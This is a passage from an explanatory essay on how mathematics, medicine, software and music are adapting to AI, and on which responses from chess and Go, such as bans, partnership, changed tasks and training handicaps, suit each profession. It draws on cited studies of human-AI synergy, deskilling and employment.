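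The share of mathematics papers that used AI is uncertain, mainly because many papers have no statement about it. De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, read 152 papers posted in two fields during one week in September. Of these, 53 had a statement that AI was used for the mathematics, 8 that it was used for other purposes, and 6 that it was not used at all. The other 85 had no statement. If all the statements were accurate, between 35% and 91% of the papers used AI for mathematics. De Bie wrote to every paper's authors and received 33 replies. Several respondents promised to add a statement, but some refused to name the model they had used.

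### What young mathematicians expect

The best evidence on newcomers comes from *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), a survey by three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It collected anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. According to DeepTech, the three researchers had planned a small survey for their own department, but the link spread.

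Of the respondents, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three quarters said the speed of AI's progress had reduced their motivation. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 76.3% expect more difficulty getting an academic post. More than half of those who use AI in their research don't enjoy it, but over 60% pay for a subscription themselves. About 17% spend $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, often from a modest stipend. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind colleagues who publish faster.

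The 268 respondents were not a random sample, and people who worry about AI were probably more likely to fill in the form and pass it on. The 69.9% could therefore be off by more than the roughly 5.5 percentage points expected for a random sample of that size. The survey also began less than two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, when feelings were strong. But nearly everyone answered before OpenAI released its 700 papers, and everyone answered before the news about the Riemann hypothesis. "Less likely to stay" also includes someone whose chances fell from 95% to 90%, so headlines about 70% wanting to leave are exaggerated. Finding out how many actually leave would require following the same people for several years.

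Supervisors have begun to adjust. In October, researchers in symplectic geometry, a branch of mathematics that grew out of mechanics, published advice for doctoral students. According to Torres, they recommend that students decide for themselves which questions matter and verify every result AI gives them. Grant Sanderson, who makes the popular 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, is more optimistic and argues that there has never been a better time to enter the field.

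### Medicine: better diagnoses and staged permission

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

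Nori and colleagues (2025) described an earlier version of the test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. The doctor or the system begins with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals only what they request. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors, who among other things keep a list of likely diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis and watch the cost. The physicians in that version of the test had no reference materials and got only 20% of the cases right, so the conditions of such a comparison may matter a good deal.

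The results on emergency cases are more useful for ordinary medicine than those on hard cases from journals, which publish such cases because they are unusual. But even in the emergency cases, the physicians could not examine a patient, ask a colleague or refer the case to a specialist, and the system did not have to deal with a patient who forgets a symptom or describes it badly.

In practice a doctor would usually work with the system. *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) cites a randomised trial of 70 clinicians in which a second opinion from AI raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82%, while the doctors kept responsibility for the decision. Testing for synergy, where the team outperforms both the doctor alone and the AI alone, would also require the AI's own score on the same cases. The meta-analysis mentioned with centaur chess, *When combinations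 of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found no synergy on average. Teams tended to fall furthest short of their stronger member working alone when that member was the AI.

Utah lets AI make some prescribing decisions without a doctor's visit. The state had already allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Oversight loosens in stages, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

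| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample |

These numbers are large enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the physicians find no serious mistake in the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. If they still find none after 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. That is probably acceptable for acne creams, because few mistakes would do lasting harm. A state that wanted to extend the scheme to more dangerous drugs would need far longer stages.

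Physicians can supervise AI only as long as they keep their own skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. It compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction, measuring how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

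The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the centres did not assign patients at random, and the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not correct for. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may have become less attentive when the familiar highlights were missing, which would be easier to reverse. All of them were experienced, so the study can't show what happens to trainees who learn with the AI from the start.

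Radiology is still training newcomers, although many people expected AI to prevent this. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. In September 2025 Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress magazine that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 training positions in radiology that year, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists also do much besides reading images, such as talking to patients and other doctors. However, these figures predate Microsoft's study, and hospitals plan training positions years ahead.

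### Software: from writing code to reviewing it

Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers increasingly tell the model what to build, then review what it produces, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

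The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, because a model can write a hundred lines where a good programmer would need ten. Anthropic also had an incentive to exaggerate, since it sells Claude and was addressing investors, although a false statement in such a filing would be risky. An engineer who is responsible for 45 times as much code can't read all of it as closely as before, so automatic tests and other copies of the model must do part of the review.

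Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so they have had to write rules on the use of AI. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with AI tools. The developers of the Linux kernel accept such code, but only a person may sign it off and take legal responsibility for it, and they ask contributors to name the tool. In January 2026 the makers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, ended cash rewards for reports of security flaws after receiving too many worthless reports from people using AI.

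Several studies suggest that young programmers have lost work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its late 2022 peak, while employment of older developers had kept growing. Overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic and higher interest rates could also explain the decline, so the researchers compared workers within the same company. Employment of the youngest workers still fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed occupations.

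*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) found a similar pattern among companies that had advertised jobs for people to introduce AI. These companies came to employ fewer juniors than others did, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more. Companies that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, but the effect is more credible because two different methods gave similar results. Both studies cover a period before AI wrote most of the code at leading laboratories, so the effect on hiring could be much larger by now.

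Those who do get a job may learn less from it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, by Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026), reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, most of them junior. They all worked with an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz without help. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, and the assistant did not make the work significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. The quiz came right after a short task, so it measured what people learned in one sitting, not their skill after a year.

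### Music: labels, filters and fraud

Anyone can now produce a complete song with vocals by typing a description. In a 2025 survey commissioned by the French streaming service Deezer, 97% of 9,000 listeners failed to tell which of three tracks AI had made. Deezer reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

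Deezer keeps AI-generated tracks but labels them and leaves them out of its recommendations. It identifies them with software rather than relying on uploaders to disclose them. Afchar and colleagues, who work for the company, explained why this is possible in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025). A music generator first produces a compressed version of the sound, then expands it in several steps. The expansion leaves small, regularly spaced peaks in the frequency spectrum, which people can't hear but a program can detect. The pattern depends on how the generator is built, so Deezer has to update its detector when new generators appear. If the detector wrongly flagged a musician's recording, Deezer would leave that recording out of its recommendations too.

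Few people listen to these tracks. They account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent. If that share still held, genuine streams of these tracks would make up as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on the service. Fraudsters upload many songs, have bots play each one a moderate number of times so that no single track attracts attention, and collect the royalties. American prosecutors charged a man in 2024 with making more than $10 million this way. Deezer excludes fraudulent streams when it calculates royalties, because they would otherwise take money from the pool it shares among musicians.

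Deezer makes AI tracks hard to come across, so the low figures don't prove that listeners reject AI music. In January 2026 a largely AI-generated song reached the top of Spotify's chart in Sweden, but the Swedish record industry's association excluded it from the official national chart. The same month Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned music made wholly or mostly with AI. Record companies have begun to sell licences to the makers of music generators. Universal settled its lawsuit against one such company, Udio, in October 2025 and agreed to develop a service with it.

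New musicians still appear to be losing little in direct royalties. CISAC, an international federation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, forecast in December 2024 that AI would put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. Its members have an interest in a high figure, and Deezer's streaming figures are far below that level. But streaming data don't cover commissions for advertisements, games and background music. Beginners often live on this work, and its customers may not care who wrote the piece.

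## Judging which responses carry over to a profession

Chess federations ban engines during play, which seems reasonable because a game is supposed to be difficult. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". *What Is a Game?* (Suits, 1967) gives a longer definition. A player tries to bring about some state of affairs, such as a ball in a hole, using only the means that the rules permit. The rules exclude more efficient means, and the player accepts this restriction solely because it makes the activity possible.

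Suits contrasts games with work, in which people look for the most efficient way to reach a goal. He imagines being in a labyrinth when a friend in a helicopter offers him a lift. He would accept if he only wanted to be outside, but decline if he wanted to find his own way through. A chess player who refuses an engine's help also wants to find the way unaided, while a patient with an undiagnosed illness just wants to get well. The Marginalian (2026) quotes Suits as calling it "a decidedly irrational thing to do" to add needless obstacles to anything but a game.

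The main objection to copying the responses of chess and Go in a profession is that professions restrict their methods for reasons outside the activity. Suits describes a man who could save a colleague only by shooting the attacker, but refuses because he believes killing is wrong. He is following a moral rule, not playing a game. By the same reasoning, a hospital may ban an AI tool to protect patients' records, but not to keep diagnosis challenging for doctors. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, points out that for Suits the rules of a game also enable something. The ban on engines makes a contest between humans possible, whereas a ban on diagnostic AI would not enable anything the patient came for.

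### Work valued for who does it

The objection applies only to work where the client cares about nothing but the result. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people would give to humans even if machines did it better and more cheaply. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers.

Such jobs depend on customers being able to tell a human from a machine, preferring the human even when the machine has an equal or better record, and having enough income to pay for one. Korinek and Juelfs doubt the first two conditions. They suggest that a robot priest could pass for human, and that an artificial judge might be more accurate and less biased. But citizens may want human judges and lawmakers so that they can hold a person responsible for decisions. This reason has little to do with nostalgia, and a machine's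 lower error rate doesn't remove it.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas (2026) is more optimistic, and expects jobs to move into a "relational sector" that includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and art. As machines make ordinary goods cheaper, people have more money left, and richer people spend more of it on services where it matters that a human provides them. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, but the ratio was much larger for categories such as dining out and education. Imas claims only that this sector will remain substantial in rich countries, and accepts that labour's share of total income may shrink.

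He also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-generated one by only 21%. These figures show that AI involvement makes an object feel less exclusive, but they don't measure how much more people pay for a human nurse.

### What people pay for human-made work

According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), many studies have found that people rate paintings, music and other creative work lower when told that a machine made it, even if the work is identical. Possible explanations include that people value the effort behind a work and its connection to a maker. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of 70 students said they would pay more for human-made creative work.

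People may say they would pay more for human work, but experiments with real money show a weaker preference. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story written by GPT-4. Half knew this, and the rest believed an acclaimed author had written it. Participants could then give up part of a 50-cent bonus to read the ending. The AI label lowered their ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but the average bid differed by only about 1% between the groups. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, yet even among them the label had no significant effect on bids.

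The result was different for music. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, found that listeners preferred AI-generated songs to human-made ones when they didn't know the origin. When told the songs were AI-generated, they were less keen to hear them again and would pay less for them. Pop listeners accounted for most of the effect. In an earlier experiment with electronic dance music, the AI label made no difference to ratings.

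The largest of these experiments found no premium for human work. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had participants design small computer games with an AI coding agent, then had other participants try the games and bid real money to play them. Without labels, bids for games that AI had designed alone were 6.8 cents higher than bids for games with a human designer. With labels, the difference was 6.0 cents, so telling people about the human designer hardly narrowed the gap. Telling them that the designer would receive the money didn't help either.

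These results cast doubt on a general premium for human work, at least for cheap entertainment by strangers. Imas's argument is more plausible for a therapist or teacher whom the client has known for years, because the personal relationship is part of what the client buys, but none of these experiments tested that case.

### Five questions to ask

Whether a response from games suits a profession depends on five questions. Most jobs combine several tasks, and the answers can differ between them.

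| Question | Answer that supports the response | Response from games |
|---|---|---|
| Does the buyer want the result, or a human doing the work? | A human doing the work | Ban |
| Does the human add synergy, measured against the machine alone? | Yes | Partnership |
| Can hidden machine use be detected, and does it harm anyone? | Yes to both | Ban with enforcement |
| Can the task be redefined so that human skill counts again? | Yes, and the buyer loses nothing | Changed task |
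| Do beginners still get the practice that makes experts? | No | Training use, sometimes with a handicap |

It makes sense to consider first what the buyer wants. If the buyer wants only the result, being able to enforce a ban on machine help doesn't justify it. The harm a ban would prevent also matters, because enforcement is expensive and sometimes punishes innocent people. A poker player who secretly uses a solver takes money from other players, but a novelist who secretly uses a spelling checker harms nobody.

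A handicap in a profession would mean weakening the machine, or giving the human extra time or information, until the human can contribute. Shin Jin-seo's two-stone handicap against KataGo put nobody at risk, but a weakened machine in a hospital or on a building site could injure someone. Handicaps therefore belong in training exercises.

### The evidence on synergy

The best general evidence on synergy comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that found none on average. They searched 5,126 papers and identified 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 results.

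Hedges' g divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which puts different kinds of score on one scale so they can be combined. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 means that the average team result is at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
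| Team against the better partner alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks only | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as a list of diagnoses. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 results and so could be due to chance, but the difference between that gain and the loss in decision tasks is statistically significant.

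One group of experiments illustrates why it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in each experiment. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

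The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor forecast for any particular job. Using the higher-scoring partner as the baseline also makes that baseline slightly too high, because some of that partner's lead may be luck, but this bias probably doesn't account for a loss as large as −0.54.

The sample ended in June 2023, and AI has become much stronger since. A rough calculation from the table suggests that the human was the better partner in about 30% of the results. If that share fell to 10% and nothing else changed, the average synergy would drop from −0.23 to about −0.44.

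Conlon and Schwardmann's games provide a newer test on a creation task, the type of task on which the older experiments were most encouraging. Participants sent three rounds of instructions to the coding agent and tried out the game between rounds. In the AI-only version, a language model sent the same agent a single message and never saw the game. Buyers still offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-AI teams' games. Nobody measured what the people could have made without AI, but synergy was at most −10 cents because the AI alone beat the teams by 10 cents.

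Professional designers and other creative workers did better than amateurs but still lost to the AI. The participants had only minutes to work on each game, and a professional with several weeks might well add something. Conlon and Schwardmann also caution that their results may not extend to bestselling books and music, or to scientific research.

Evidence on human partnerships with language models is still limited, even in chess, where performance is easy to score. Ciancarini and Pareschi found 28 recent chess studies involving these models, but none directly measured synergy.

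### A diagnostician

A patient wants the correct diagnosis, which is a reason not to ban AI. Patients also want someone to listen and explain, and that part of the job may stay human for longer. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey with about 2,400 usable answers, the median respondent would pay $5 a month for an AI agent for medicine and physical health, but $2 for one offering mental health and emotional support. The second amount may be lower because people prefer human comfort, or because they can already talk to a chatbot for free.

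The case for partnership is uncertain. In Microsoft's study, the AI system got 80% of the emergency cases right, far more than the physicians did. A physician who reviews its answers in 100 such cases can correct up to 20 mistakes, but can also overrule up to 80 correct diagnoses. If he wrongly overrules 5% of the correct ones, he loses four, so he has to fix more than four of the 20 mistakes to improve on the system's accuracy. The hotel-review experiment suggests that people who are much less accurate than the AI often fail to fix more answers than they spoil. Doctors may do better when they have examined the patient and know something the system doesn't.

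To test whether a doctor and a system diagnose better together than either does alone, a hospital could have each record a diagnosis before seeing the other's, then compare both diagnoses and their joint decision with what the illness turned out to be. The hospital could also divide the work in advance, with the doctor examining the patient and the system interpreting the findings. Only three of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed assigned separate subtasks this way. Their average gain was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be a loss.

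Hospitals can log AI use on their own computers, but not on a doctor's phone. If a doctor secretly consults an AI and gets the diagnosis right, the patient benefits. The dangers are that the doctor sends private records to an outside company or signs off on an answer without checking it. Hospitals can address these dangers better by approving specific tools and recording who checked each answer than by banning AI.

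Hospitals can change doctors' jobs by giving them more time to examine patients, explain treatments and find out which risks each patient would accept. They should not withhold test results from a diagnostic system to make its contest with doctors fairer. Unlike shuffling the starting pieces in chess, this would harm people, because patients would get worse diagnoses.

Beginners need the most protection, since even experienced doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study found fewer growths on their own after using the AI than they had before. A medical school can borrow the Go players' routine and have students commit to a diagnosis, with reasons, before they see the system's. When the class works on old cases with known outcomes, a teacher can handicap the system by hiding some of the test results from it. For diagnosticians, then, the answers favour using the system for training and changing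 the job, and they support partnership only where someone has measured a gain.

### A research mathematician

Different people want different things from mathematics. An engineer who needs a theorem wants the result, and has no reason to care whether a human proved it. Other mathematicians may want to understand why it is true, and the 25 Fields medallists called that understanding the real goal. Some people solve problems for the same reason that others play chess. They are free to refuse a machine's help, but a research council has little reason to pay for their work unless it leads to understanding or trains somebody.

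To measure synergy, a research council could give identical AI agents the same open problems and computing power, and assign a mathematician to half of them. Without a comparable attempt by the AI alone, a single success by a mathematician working with an AI can't show what the mathematician added.

Partnership between people and machines is safer in mathematics than in medicine. A doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis may harm the patient, whereas a proof checker such as Lean rejects a mathematician's false step, so the suggestion wastes computing time but can't make the finished proof wrong. A mathematician whose ideas usually fail could still be a useful partner if one in a hundred greatly shortens the search. Human judgement may matter longest in choosing definitions and deciding which theorems are worth proving, because the checker doesn't assess either.

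Hidden AI use is hard to detect in mathematics, since a proof can look the same whoever found it. Readers lose little if a correct theorem came from a machine, but a university may wrongly hire the person who hid it over a more honest candidate. Disclosure is therefore the sensible rule for papers. A ban makes more sense for examinations and perhaps for part of a job interview, because someone can supervise a candidate for a few hours, as arbiters supervise players at a chess tournament.

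Mathematicians can change their tasks more freely than doctors, because usually nobody is waiting for urgent help. The organisers of the Caltech event, for example, replaced open problems with new proofs of old results. Universities could also give more credit for asking good questions or for turning a machine's proof into something a student can follow. AI may soon be better at these tasks too, so such changes may not last. Kramnik similarly expected no-castling chess to stay fresh only until players had worked out its openings.

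Doctoral students in mathematics have traditionally learned by working on small open problems, which AI can now often solve first. A supervisor can choose a problem that AI has already solved, withhold the solution and compare it with the student's at the end. The supervisor can also limit the AI to one hint a week, a handicap that harms no client. But the student needs examiners who will accept a year spent on a known result, and employers who don't favour candidates who used AI to publish five papers in the same time. Mathematics could use all five responses, with bans limited to supervised tests and handicaps to training.

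### Whether partnership is only a passing phase

In the comment that avturchin reposted, Gwern Branwen used chess and Go to argue that a human partner soon becomes a liability. Partnership may last longer in open-ended work.

The rules of chess fix the goal, but in much professional work somebody still has to decide what to aim for. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that people who would only worsen a machine's individual decisions can still be useful when they set objectives, choose tools, handle exceptions and oversee the whole process. A chess engine also has complete information about the position, whereas a diagnostic system may have no data showing that the patient is limping. Some tasks may be impossible for either a person or a machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues had to exclude these because they needed a solo score for each partner, so their average may miss some of the best partnerships.

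Laws that require a human signature will also preserve jobs, but that doesn't show that the people in those jobs improve the work. For example, a doctor who approves every prescription without changing any adds accountability but doesn't make the prescriptions better.

Other evidence suggests that partnership could end quickly even in open-ended work. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, buyers found the AI's games more creative as well as more polished, although many people had expected human taste to remain valuable after machines took over routine tasks. The human advantage in information may also shrink, because systems such as Microsoft's already question patients and order tests. Setting goals takes much less labour than carrying them out, so if one doctor can set the policy for a system that sees thousands of patients, most of the jobs will disappear even though the partnership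 continues.

People may also fail to notice when they stop being useful. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateur designers expected their own games to earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read its ideas. Most professionals never see such a direct comparison, so they may keep overruling a better machine for years.

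Gwern's prediction is probably right for individual decisions with a clear measure of success, such as identifying a disease from a complete set of test results. It is less convincing where people have to decide what success means or supply information that the machine can't get. Chess players had about twenty years between the first Advanced Chess match and the last of Edwards's discoveries in correspondence play. A profession that starts a partnership now can't count on having that long, and should compare the human, the machine and the team again whenever a much stronger model appears.
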